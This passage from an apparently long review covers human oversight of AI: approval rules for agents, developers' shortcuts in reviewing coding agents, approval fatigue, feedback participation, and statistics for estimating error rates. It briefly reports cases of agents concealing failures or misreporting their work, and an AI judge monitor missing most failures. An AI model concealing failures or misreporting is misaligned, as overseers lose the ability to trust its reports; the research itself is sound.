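| User approves every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model decides what to ask about | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| User writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Writing rules gave people less protection, mainly because few of the rules settled in advance whether the agent could act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They usually said yes when asked, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

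It isn't clear why they approved so many requests. Part of the reason may be that the people most opposed to an action had already banned it, so the agent asked only the others. But even if we count every action blocked by a "never" rule as a refusal, users approved 58% of the actions under an "ask" or "never" rule, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything individually. Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that any request the rules didn't block was reasonable. These users felt about as much in control as the other groups did, so asking them whether they felt in control would not have revealed the problem.

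Some of these approvals may have been sensible. A traveller might welcome unrequested travel insurance for $12, and nobody in the simulation could lose real money. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, and the difference between that group and the AI model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison with approving every action was more reliable.

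The group that dealt with the most requests also blocked the most unrequested actions. But these participants spent an average of 142 seconds on the task, and people who use an agent all day may tire of prompts and behave very differently.

### How developers oversee coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in the summer of 2025 with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Most did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, for example by listing things it must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work and concentrated on reviewing the result.

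Some reviewed strictly. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues might rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. But agents produce a lot of code, developers understand it less well than code they wrote themselves, and each correction can introduce changes elsewhere that need another review. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

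- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the output and the agent's summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably the riskiest of these, because developers then check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". A log would show a complete review, even though the reviewer admitted to being no judge of the language.

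Relying on tests is easier to defend if a person checks the tests. One developer argued that people who took full responsibility for the test cases could ignore the code being tested. But if the agent writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and participants mostly gave their agents small tasks. The interviews also can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because the researchers did not check the code.

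### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the way companies design agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than users can read them. Repeated requests for approval cause approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time, users also practise the underlying work less and lose the skills they need to notice that something is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, since operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine improves.

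Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to feedback. Developers often use signs of user approval to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training can favour agents that produce smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users then become even less likely to review carefully, which makes their next approvals even less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues have not observed this in a deployed agent, but the risk is plausible and gives a strong reason not to treat a click on "approve" as evidence that an action was right.

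They propose changes to both the software and the job. An agent could ask users to record their own view before showing its recommendation, require explicit checks before consequential actions, and group related changes for users to review together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving. The heart sound trial gives reason to doubt that recording a view first will improve decisions by itself. Breaks, rotation and separate roles are attractive because they don't depend on how alert a reviewer is at a given moment, but they cost money and use up some of the time that agents are supposed to save.

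Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and the user must authorise each step. They also doubt that better explanations alone will help, since tired users may not read them.

The best reply comes from an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi also co-wrote. They call developers' shortcuts "necessary adaptations" to systems that nobody could supervise in full. On this view, it is a mistake to measure oversight by how closely a person follows every step. A developer who limits what an agent can access, agrees on a plan and writes good tests may prevent more harm than one who tries to read everything and gives up. Some of these protections, such as blocked commands, also keep working when the developer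 is tired.

This reply seems right about how to organise the work, but it doesn't resolve the worry about skill. Someone still has to know enough to write the tests and set the limits. Mitchell and colleagues also cite cases in which agents concealed failures or gave misleading accounts of what they had done. A reviewer who relied on the plan would miss such problems. But much of their evidence that ability declines comes from self-reports and from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with a chatbot. An employer could test whether overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them by following the same developers for a year and measuring how many known errors they catch, with and without regular practice at writing code.

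## What makes people willing to give feedback

An employer can require its reviewers to check an AI system's decisions but can't make them care about the job. Users and affected persons can usually choose whether to report a mistake. If they stop reporting because it seems pointless, the organisation may take their silence to mean that the system works.

### Why people adopt new software

The standard account of why people use a new system comes from research on workplace software. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) examined people's beliefs that a system would improve their job performance and that using it would be effortless. Both beliefs correlated with greater use, usefulness more strongly than ease. Davis also suggested that ease may matter partly because an easy system seems more useful.

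*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) compared eight theories of this kind, using data from four organisations over six months, and combined the theories into one with four factors. The last column of the table applies each factor to feedback.

| Factor | Meaning for new software | Possible meaning for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness | The system will help me do my job better | My report will get a mistake fixed |
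| Effort | The system is easy to use | I can find the form and fill it in quickly |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | My manager, colleagues or adviser want me to report errors |
| Supporting conditions | My organisation has the equipment and support I need | I have the time, the evidence and someone to ask for help |

Expected usefulness was the strongest predictor of whether people intended to use a system. But the person who gives feedback may not be the one who benefits from it. Someone who appeals a refused treatment hopes to get it, whereas rating a chatbot's answer mostly helps later users. Some eBay users thought preset categories made it more likely that somebody would act on their feedback, which suggests they weren't sure anyone would. People can also misjudge their chances. Patients and doctors appeal few Medicare Advantage denials, although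 most appeals succeed.

The effort needed to use a system influenced people's intentions to use it only right after training, and stopped mattering as they got used to the system. Most people appeal too rarely to get used to an appeals system, so effort probably stays important for them. In Ofcom's trial, more people reported video clips when a visible flag replaced a menu option. The flag may have saved them effort, or just reminded them that they could report.

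Venkatesh and colleagues found that social influence mattered only where use was mandatory, and that its effect faded with experience. A manager's attitude may therefore influence reviewers considerably but have little effect on chatbot users. Supporting conditions became more important over time. By the end of the study, people who felt they lacked the resources to use a system used it less, whatever they had intended.

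Much of this is reasoning by analogy, because neither paper studied feedback forms. Trials such as Ofcom's give fairly direct evidence about effort. The evidence that people report more when they expect results comes mostly from surveys and interviews, and there is even less evidence about social influence and supporting conditions. A company could test whether expecting results increases reporting by telling a random half of its users what earlier reports had changed, then comparing how many real errors each half reported.

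Asking people whether they would report an error is a poor substitute for such a test. In one of Venkatesh and colleagues' analyses, people's intentions and their sense of control together explained less than 40% of the variation in how much they used a system.

### Who gives feedback on ChatGPT

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about how and why they gave feedback. More than three quarters were under 35, and 63% were men. Four in ten had done more than experiment with AI or data science tools before ChatGPT.

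| Type of feedback | Respondents who had given it | Of those, share who gave it at least about half the times they used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 76% | 53% |
| Comparison with a regenerated answer | 63% | 47% |
| Written comment | 29% | 26% |

We can't tell from these figures how common feedback is, because Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who had given feedback and screened many of the respondents for it. Respondents also reported their habits from memory. Google's logs, by contrast, showed that its developers hardly ever rated their coding assistant's answers.

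The survey is more useful for comparing which people give feedback. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before were somewhat more likely to write a comment. Both associations were weak. If they hold more widely, a company that relies on comments will hear less from people who know little about AI, who may most need help noticing the AI's mistakes.

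Among the 152 people who had written comments, the most common main motive was to contribute to AI development. Others wanted to comment on their own use of ChatGPT, report a technical fault or suggest a feature. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives.

Of the 152 respondents, 17 had heard back from OpenAI, and nearly all of those were satisfied with the response. Almost half neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had addressed their reason for writing. This is some evidence against the idea that people give feedback only when they expect a result. A general wish to help may be enough to prompt a quick comment. But people who had given up on ChatGPT, or on giving feedback, were less likely to take the survey.

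Of the respondents who gave feedback, 95% said it was easy. Among the 78 who had used none of the three methods, the most common reason was not knowing they could, given by 35%.

### Individual ratings and group discussion

Cooper and Zafiroglu also analysed what ChatGPT's interface made easy, difficult or impossible. A thumbs rating took one click, and the comment box had checkboxes for marking an answer as harmful, untrue or unhelpful. But users rated answers alone, with no way to see that others had reported the same fault, discuss whether it was one, or submit a complaint as a group.

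Users also couldn't change a rating later. This is a problem for oversight because people often discover errors after the conversation ends. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to advice about a tax deadline, and learned a month later that the date was wrong, could not withdraw the rating.

Only people who had prompted ChatGPT for an answer could use the buttons. This excluded people who might be affected by an answer they never saw.

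About a fifth of respondents had shared feedback through other channels, most often X, and some took part in dedicated forums. These discussions can reveal patterns that no single user could see. But a company has to find them, and it may not be able to match a public complaint to the conversation that prompted it.

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's design steers users towards complaints about performance and away from social questions. That is plausible, but the survey did not compare ChatGPT with a different interface. Users may complain more about performance because they run into more wrong answers than ethical problems. OpenAI had also asked for reports of harm when it launched ChatGPT, and ran a competition that offered winners $500 in credits for its software.

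One proposal is for companies to hold continuing discussions with the public about what language models are for, as well as asking which answers people prefer. Discussion is better suited than voting to questions such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice at all. But it takes far more time than a click, so it could attract an even narrower group of people than ratings do, unless the company pays or recruits participants. For ordinary errors, a simpler improvement would be to let users revise their ratings and see whether others have reported the same problem.

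### Does correcting an AI lower trust in it?

Asking people to correct an AI may change what they think of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 online workers 90 photographs each, in three rounds. They told the workers that an AI had drawn boxes around the human faces, but the researchers had prepared the boxes themselves, with errors in 18 of the photographs.

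About half of the participants corrected the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. They believed the system was learning from their corrections, and waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and believed the researchers would look at their answers afterwards. In each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

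People who corrected the system thought it was less accurate and trusted it less, even when its accuracy improved. They noticed when it got better, and those who saw it improve were more confident that it was using their corrections than those who saw no change.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the errors better because they had spent time fixing them. They may also have resented the extra work. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Lower trust isn't always bad. A reviewer who tends to accept whatever the machine proposes might do better if they remember its mistakes vividly, though one who underestimates a good system may override correct decisions.

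The two groups differed both in how they gave feedback and in whether they thought the system was learning from it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested these two factors separately in an experiment with 107 people and a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. People who corrected the boxes were more likely to say the system had got worse over time, but the differences in trust and estimated accuracy were not statistically significant.

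The paper's abstract gives a stronger impression by stating that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. The experiment reused data from the 2020 study for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent replication.

Two further experiments used a task with more room for opinion. A program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each choice. One group believed they were only doing quality control. A second group corrected the program's choices and rated its words, and a third did the same but also picked better words. The first experiment involved 144 online workers, and the second involved 94 students and varied the order of the passages.

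Neither experiment found a difference in trust or estimated accuracy between the groups. Participants in every group thought the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. When the task involved faces, people had thought a system whose accuracy was also constant was getting worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that choosing words felt to participants like teaching the program to think as they did, whereas moving boxes felt like correcting its mistakes.

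That is a reasonable guess, but the tasks differed in other ways. The five words helped explain the program's decision, while a box around a face was part of the answer. Also, judging whether a passage came from a history book was no more subjective than judging whether a photograph contained a face. To test the guess, an experiment would have to vary only how subjective the feedback was.

If the explanation is right, users' trust could fall most when they are asked for the feedback that overseers need most. A wrong income figure, like a missed face, has a correct answer. But participants in these experiments had to respond to every item, whereas users normally report an error because they have already noticed it and it bothers them. The evidence is too weak to justify asking users for fewer corrections to protect their trust, and doing so would also remove one way for a company to find out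 whether its system deserves that trust.

### When people think nobody is listening

Honeycutt and colleagues originally expected trust to depend on how the system responded to feedback, because research on human decision-makers suggested it would. Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995) found that members of decision-making teams put more trust in leaders who considered their input. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996) found that people thought a procedure was fairer when they had a say in it. Honeycutt and colleagues report that in both studies, ignoring people's input reduced their trust.

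Stumpf and colleagues found in 2008 that users largely wanted to give feedback to intelligent systems. But according to Honeycutt and colleagues, users who felt that their feedback had changed nothing could end up more frustrated than if they had never been able to give any.

The face experiments don't contradict this. The system ignored every correction, but participants couldn't know that, and those in the 2026 experiment who thought it was learning tended to slightly agree that it used their feedback correctly. The result also had no effect on their lives. Someone who reports the same error in a benefits decision three times is much more likely to notice that nothing has changed.

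Organisations can also encourage feedback by showing people what it achieves. Rashid and colleagues reported in 2006 that people participated more in social groups when they saw the value of their contributions. That research did not concern AI errors, but the approach is cheap enough to try.

### What reviewers want from the job

Reviewers can lose interest even when they have a duty to give feedback. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) reports on four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

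Most began by regrading the answers themselves and comparing the results. They soon realised that they couldn't finish this way, and several felt frustrated, bored or useless. They then discussed checking only some of the answers, such as those with full marks or no marks, or those of students who had narrowly failed. Some considered choosing whatever was easiest or most fun to check.

Reviewers' motives can affect which errors they find. One participant concentrated on answers the AI had given full marks because that seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another, who argued that extra points don't hurt a student, looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly and had a better time. Most people would probably rather help a student than penalise one, but if every reviewer on a team followed that preference, answers the AI graded too generously would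 go uncorrected.

The groups wanted to understand their role and the AI, do something meaningful, and have contact with other people. In a second session they drew interfaces that might help. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with other tutors. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade, so that reviewers wouldn't feel obliged to judge every test. This might save time, but nobody could then tell from the log whether a reviewer had checked a grade or never looked at it.

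Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with SMART, a theory from work psychology that says good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. They then listed 12 things to consider when designing an oversight interface. The workshops did not test whether any of the 12 would help reviewers catch more errors, and a 20-minute exercise can't show much about how people feel after months of the same work.

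### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed reviewers for much longer. At Saarland University in Germany, 159 students on a statistics course used an AI learning assistant to work through exercises. Over three months, eight tutors read anonymised conversations and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. Each had to review at least five conversations a week, alongside teaching and grading. The researchers, who did not run the course, attended the tutors' weekly meetings, gave them four questionnaires and held workshops after weeks 6 and 12.

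By the first workshop, most tutors found the work repetitive and were unsure what the assistant was supposed to do. Seven of the eight did not know whether their comments had any effect. The comments had changed nothing yet, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality and how they might alter the assistant before exposing students to the changes. This was sensible, but it meant the tutors gave feedback for two months without seeing any result.

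In week nine, the researchers changed six things.

| Change | What it did | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control, though the work still felt repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation and a comment for colleagues to see | It created a sense of community |
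| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | They valued it but wanted it more often |
| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | One tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Sent a student a message, to which the student could not reply | Some used it to intervene more directly, and one used it to correct the AI |
| Change to the AI's behaviour | Revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments | It made the purpose of the work clearer, but they wanted continuous changes |

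The assistant's revised instructions were to explain context briefly and give away less in its hints. After seeing this change, the tutors had a clearer idea of what their work was for, and several talked about improving the assistant for future students. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight also reported a greater sense of mastery, and the other reported no change.

Tutors praised the contact with colleagues, but all but one rated the work as only as sociable as before or less so. The researchers suggest that having some contact made tutors notice how little there was. Tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels, so the new page partly moved an existing habit into the official system.

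At the final workshop, all eight participants still raised concerns about whether their feedback mattered. One had noticed the change in the assistant but saw no steady improvement in its answers afterward. Another asked whether anyone would value the reviews and use them.

Eight people are too few to show how common these reactions are, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface. They also got all six changes at once, near the end of a busy semester, so it is hard to know which helped. The study also didn't measure whether tutors spotted more of the assistant's mistakes. It gives good reason to think reviewers care about the effects of their work, but not that happier reviewers are more accurate.

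### What an interface can't fix

Some of the tutors' complaints have fairly simple remedies. The tutors suggested grouping similar conversations so that one comment could cover several, and using a quick thumbs rating when no explanation was needed. The researchers also consider having tutors review summaries of grouped conversations, which would make the work more varied, but tutors could then miss errors that the summaries left out.

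Several tutors liked learning from how the assistant answered students. That could keep them interested even if nobody acted on their comments, but the researchers see a risk in designing for it. Tutors who learn from the assistant what a good hint looks like may become less able to recognise bad hints.

The disagreement over what the assistant should do is harder to solve. One tutor realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. An interface can show tutors where their judgements conflict, but somebody still has to decide, for example, how much of a solution a hint may reveal. The researchers argue that the teaching team, the organisation using the AI or its provider should make these decisions. Without an agreed standard, the tutors' comments can't reliably show whether the assistant made a mistake.

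An interface also can't make feedback matter if nobody acts on it. A feedback inbox could show a tutor that their comment had led the teaching team to change the assistant, but only if the team had done so. More frequent updates would probably have reassured the tutors, but the lecturer's team would have had to spend more time reading comments, settling conflicts and testing changes.

An organisation should not accept every suggestion, since some will be wrong and others will contradict each other, but it can tell people what it decided and why. Korsgaard and colleagues found that people trusted leaders who considered their input, which requires less than doing what they asked. If the team tells a tutor why it rejected their suggestion, the tutor at least knows that someone read it.

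## What feedback can reveal about error rates

An organisation can't tell from complaints alone how often its system is wrong, even if it reads every one. People choose whether to complain, so the cases they report differ from the cases they don't, a distortion known as selection bias.

### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

Suppose an agency uses software to refuse 100,000 benefit applications, and 6,000 of the refusals are wrong. People appeal 20% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The agency then overturns 1,200 of 5,900 appeals, an overturn rate of 20.3%, but the true error rate is 6%. The other 4,800 people whom the agency wrongly refused never appeal.

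Now suppose the agency makes appealing harder, perhaps by asking for more documents, and both appeal rates fall to 40% of their previous level.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 1,200 | 480 |
| Appeals against right refusals | 4,700 | 1,880 |
| Overturn rate | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody appeals | 4,800 | 5,520 |

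A manager who watched only the overturn rate would see no change, although the agency now corrects 60% fewer errors. The drop in appeals might even look like an improvement.

The overturn rate depends on how much more likely people are to appeal a wrong refusal than a right one. In this example, they are four times as likely. An overturn rate of 20.3% would mean that 20.3% of all refusals were wrong if people were equally likely to appeal both kinds, but only 2.5% if they were ten times as likely to appeal a wrong one. The agency can't tell from its appeals which ratio is correct.

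Appeal rates can also differ between groups. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which examines complaints to New York City's government, describes complaint counts as a measure of people's capacity to complain, which correlates strongly with income, language access and trust in government. A neighbourhood may therefore send few complaints because its housing is good or because its residents don't expect the city to help.

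### What appeals can prove

Appeals show the minimum number of errors. If reviewers overturn 1,200 refusals because they were wrong, at least 1,200 refusals were wrong, whatever made people appeal. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, turn this into a test for content moderation. They have not yet tried it on real records.

In one example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. Those reversals alone are 4.7% of removals, so the platform has missed its target, regardless of why some users appealed and others didn't.

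Some reversals don't correct errors, however, as when an insurer approves a treatment after receiving a missing document. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculate how many such reversals it would take to change the result. In this case, they would have to make up more than 36% of all reversals. The platform must also count only reversals of decisions in the same batch, or it could attribute last year's errors to this year's system.

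The test can show that a platform missed its target, but not that the platform met it. In the benefits example, appeals prove an error rate of at least 1.2%, and the minimum they can prove falls to 0.48% when appealing gets harder. Agarwal and colleagues warn that fewer reversals are never an improvement by themselves. They also warn against defining accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned. The agency would be 98.8% accurate by that definition, and could reach 99.5% just by making appeals harder.

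### Weighting by the chance of a response

If the agency knew how likely people were to appeal, it could adjust for the appeals it didn't receive. A wrong refusal has a 20% chance of leading to an appeal, so each appealed wrong refusal can count as five. Multiplying the 1,200 appealed wrong refusals by five gives the correct total of 6,000. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

But the agency knows only the overall appeal rate, which is 5.9%. Dividing 1,200 by 0.059 gives about 20,300 wrong refusals, or 20.3% of the total, which is the same as the overturn rate. The agency needs the appeal rate among those with wrong refusals, and it can't calculate that without knowing how many people it wrongly refused. Weighting separately by age or language helps only if, within each group, people are as likely to appeal a correct refusal as a wrong one. That seems unlikely, since people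 with a strong case have more reason to appeal.

Weighting also fails when some people have almost no chance of responding. If a group of applicants never received their refusal letters, the appeals that did arrive can't represent the ones this group would have made. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a similar problem in machine learning, where common corrections assume that every case has a real chance of getting a label. That assumption may be false when human decisions determine which cases get labels.

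### Random audit samples

The agency can avoid this problem by having reviewers audit a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone complained about them. The agency sets each decision's chance of selection, so it doesn't have to guess how likely people were to respond.

If the agency checks 1,000 of the 100,000 refusals, it should find about 60 wrong ones. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

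6% ± 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) = 6% ± 1.5 percentage points

The agency can therefore estimate that between 4.5% and 7.5% of refusals are wrong, or 4,500 to 7,500 people. About 95% of intervals calculated this way from repeated samples would contain the true rate. To halve the width of the interval, the agency would need to check four times as many cases.

The agency can also check some groups more closely than others, as long as it weights the results. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 refusals went to disabled applicants, and the agency checks 500 of those and 500 of the other 90,000. It finds 100 errors in the disabled group and 22 in the other. Without weighting, the estimated error rate would be 12.2% (122 in 1,000). But each checked case from the disabled group represents 20 refusals and each of the others represents 180, so the weighted estimate is 5,960 errors, or about 6%.

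The US unemployment insurance system has audited refusals this way for years. According to the Department of Labor, states select random samples every week, and independent investigators check whether each decision was right. *Workers Denied*, an issue brief for the National Employment Law Project (O'Rourke, 2025), explains that the audits cover at least 150 refusals of each of three types per state each year. Investigators use the existing file, conduct new interviews and collect new information. Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of refusals were wrong.

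The programme also reports an adjusted rate, which the Department of Labor calculates by leaving out wrong refusals that the state had already corrected or that the worker had overturned on appeal. The gap between the two rates shows the effect of those corrections. In the benefits example, the adjusted rate would be 4.8%. In a Department of Labor pilot in five states in 1997 and 1998, the states' own corrections reduced the error rate by nearly 31% for refusals based on a worker's past earnings. For the other two types of refusal, which include disputes over why someone left a job, corrections lowered the rate by only about one percentage point.

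An audit also needs a clear definition of an error. In 2023 California made some kind of error in 97% of its refusals based on earnings, but only 26% of those refusals were wrong. In most of the others, the state had not followed the procedure for checking more recent wages, but the worker would not have qualified anyway. The 97% figure is useful for fixing the procedure, but it would greatly overstate how many people wrongly lost benefits.

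A definition of error can also be too narrow. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over US veterans' benefits, audited a random sample of its decisions and reported accuracy of 91% to 95%. But when auditors found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed further, the case came back to the board nearly three-quarters of the time, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a Stanford summary of research by Daniel Ho and colleagues. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), Government Accountability Office testimony to Congress, explains that the auditors looked only for errors the board considered "undebatable".

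The three-quarters figure isn't the board's error rate either, because veterans chose which decisions to appeal and the court often sent cases back for poor explanations, which doesn't mean the outcomes were wrong. Still, an audit's small margin of error is of little use if the auditors miss important mistakes.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A random audit works for benefit refusals because an investigator can find out later whether someone qualified. Many AI systems instead make predictions, and the decision based on a prediction can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives three examples. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it grants bail, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them.

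Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes are observed. It hides one kind of mistake more than the other. A lender, for example, can count the loans that went bad but not the refused applicants who would have repaid. A model trained on the lender's records learns only from applicants someone judged a good risk, so what it learns may not apply to everyone else.

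A lender could try to estimate whether the people it refused would have repaid by looking at approved borrowers who resemble them. But loan officers may have based their decisions partly on something that isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the missing outcomes can then leave a range of possible answers. To get a single estimate, the paper assumes that the decision is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded details, and that every kind of case has some chance of either decision.

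A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. This would cost money but would show how many of them repay. Releasing a random share of the defendants who would normally be denied bail would be much harder to justify.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Now suppose the agency's reviewers sometimes make mistakes. They flag 70% of wrong refusals (their sensitivity) and leave 95% of right refusals unflagged (their specificity). In the sample of 1,000, they would flag 42 of the 60 wrong refusals and 47 of the 940 right ones. The agency would observe an error rate of 8.9%, although the true rate is 6%, and more than half of the flagged refusals would be right.

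Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, that is 0.039 ÷ 0.65, or 6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to AI models that grade other models' answers, using answers that people have also graded to estimate how often the AI judge is wrong.

The correction makes the result less precise. Even if the agency knew its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity exactly, its confidence interval would widen to between 3.3% and 8.7%. It usually has to estimate them, and small errors in those estimates can change the corrected rate substantially. If it put specificity at 97% instead of 95%, the corrected error rate would be 8.8%, and at 91% the rate would fall just below zero, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*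 (2026) reports this problem with an AI judge. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three examples for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula also becomes unstable when reviewers are barely better than chance, because its denominator is then close to zero. Nor does the formula help when a check finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that monitored customer transactions handled by AI agents and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. When such a judge finds no failures, the true rate could be almost anything, and only independent checks by people can narrow it down.

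Reviewers' mistakes affect appeals too. If the same reviewers decided the agency's 5,900 appeals, they would overturn 1,075 refusals, 235 of which were correct, and reject 360 appeals that should have succeeded.

### Agreement between reviewers

An easy way to check reviewers is to give two of them the same files. Simple agreement can be misleading, though, because when errors are rare, two people who approve nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, adjusts for this:

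kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two of the agency's reviewers, each with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, check the same 1,000 refusals and make unrelated mistakes, they would agree on about 886 files. But two people who each flagged 8.9% of files at random would agree on about 838, so kappa is only about 0.3.

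Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If only 1% of refusals were wrong, the same two reviewers would have a kappa of about 0.08, with no change in their accuracy. Comparing kappa between systems with very different error rates is therefore risky.

High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right. If two reviewers learned the same misreading of a rule in training, they would agree perfectly on the wrong answer. Low agreement is more informative, because when two reviewers disagree about a question with a right answer, at least one of them must be wrong. Disagreement may also mean that the rule is unclear.

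### Seeded cases

An organisation can check whether reviewers are right by mixing in seeded cases, which have known answers. Duolingo, for example, mixed fake cheating alerts with real ones. Airports do this on a much larger scale. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, then record whether the screener notices. The screener gets immediate feedback and checks the real bag again without the fake item.

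*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who spotted more of the fake items were more likely to catch the real ones, which is good evidence that seeded cases measure a useful skill.

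Screeners caught a larger share of the fake items than of the real ones, possibly because some of the fake images were too easy to spot. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found visible artifacts in 24% of the images it examined. An agency whose seeded cases were too easy would overestimate its reviewers' sensitivity. If it used a sensitivity of 80% in the Rogan-Gladen formula when the true figure was 70%, it would estimate an error rate of 5.2% instead of 6%.

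Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed about 100 images per screener for a rough comparison of their skill, and about twice as many for decisions with consequences, such as sending someone for retraining. The images became less useful as the average detection rate rose above 90%, because most screeners then had similar scores. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images.

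Seeded cases can also keep reviewers alert, since people tend to miss things they rarely see. The airport seeded only threats, so it could measure how many threats screeners missed but not how often they raised false alarms. Duolingo's fake alerts were all false alarms, so it could not measure how often reviewers dismissed real ones. A benefits agency would need to seed both wrong and right refusals, and make sure none of the fake decisions reached a real applicant.

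### What an override rate can mean

Organisations often report how many of an AI system's decisions their reviewers override. An override rate of 6% could arise in at least three ways:

- The AI is wrong 6% of the time, and reviewers catch every error and make none of their own.
- The AI is wrong 12% of the time, and reviewers catch half of its errors.
- The AI is always right, and reviewers wrongly change 6% of its decisions.

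A low override rate may mean that the system is good, or that reviewers are too rushed or trusting to challenge it. A high rate may mean that the system is poor, that reviewers distrust it, or that it sends them only the hardest cases. Similarly, if overrides fall after an update, the AI may have improved, or reviewers may have started clicking "accept" without looking.

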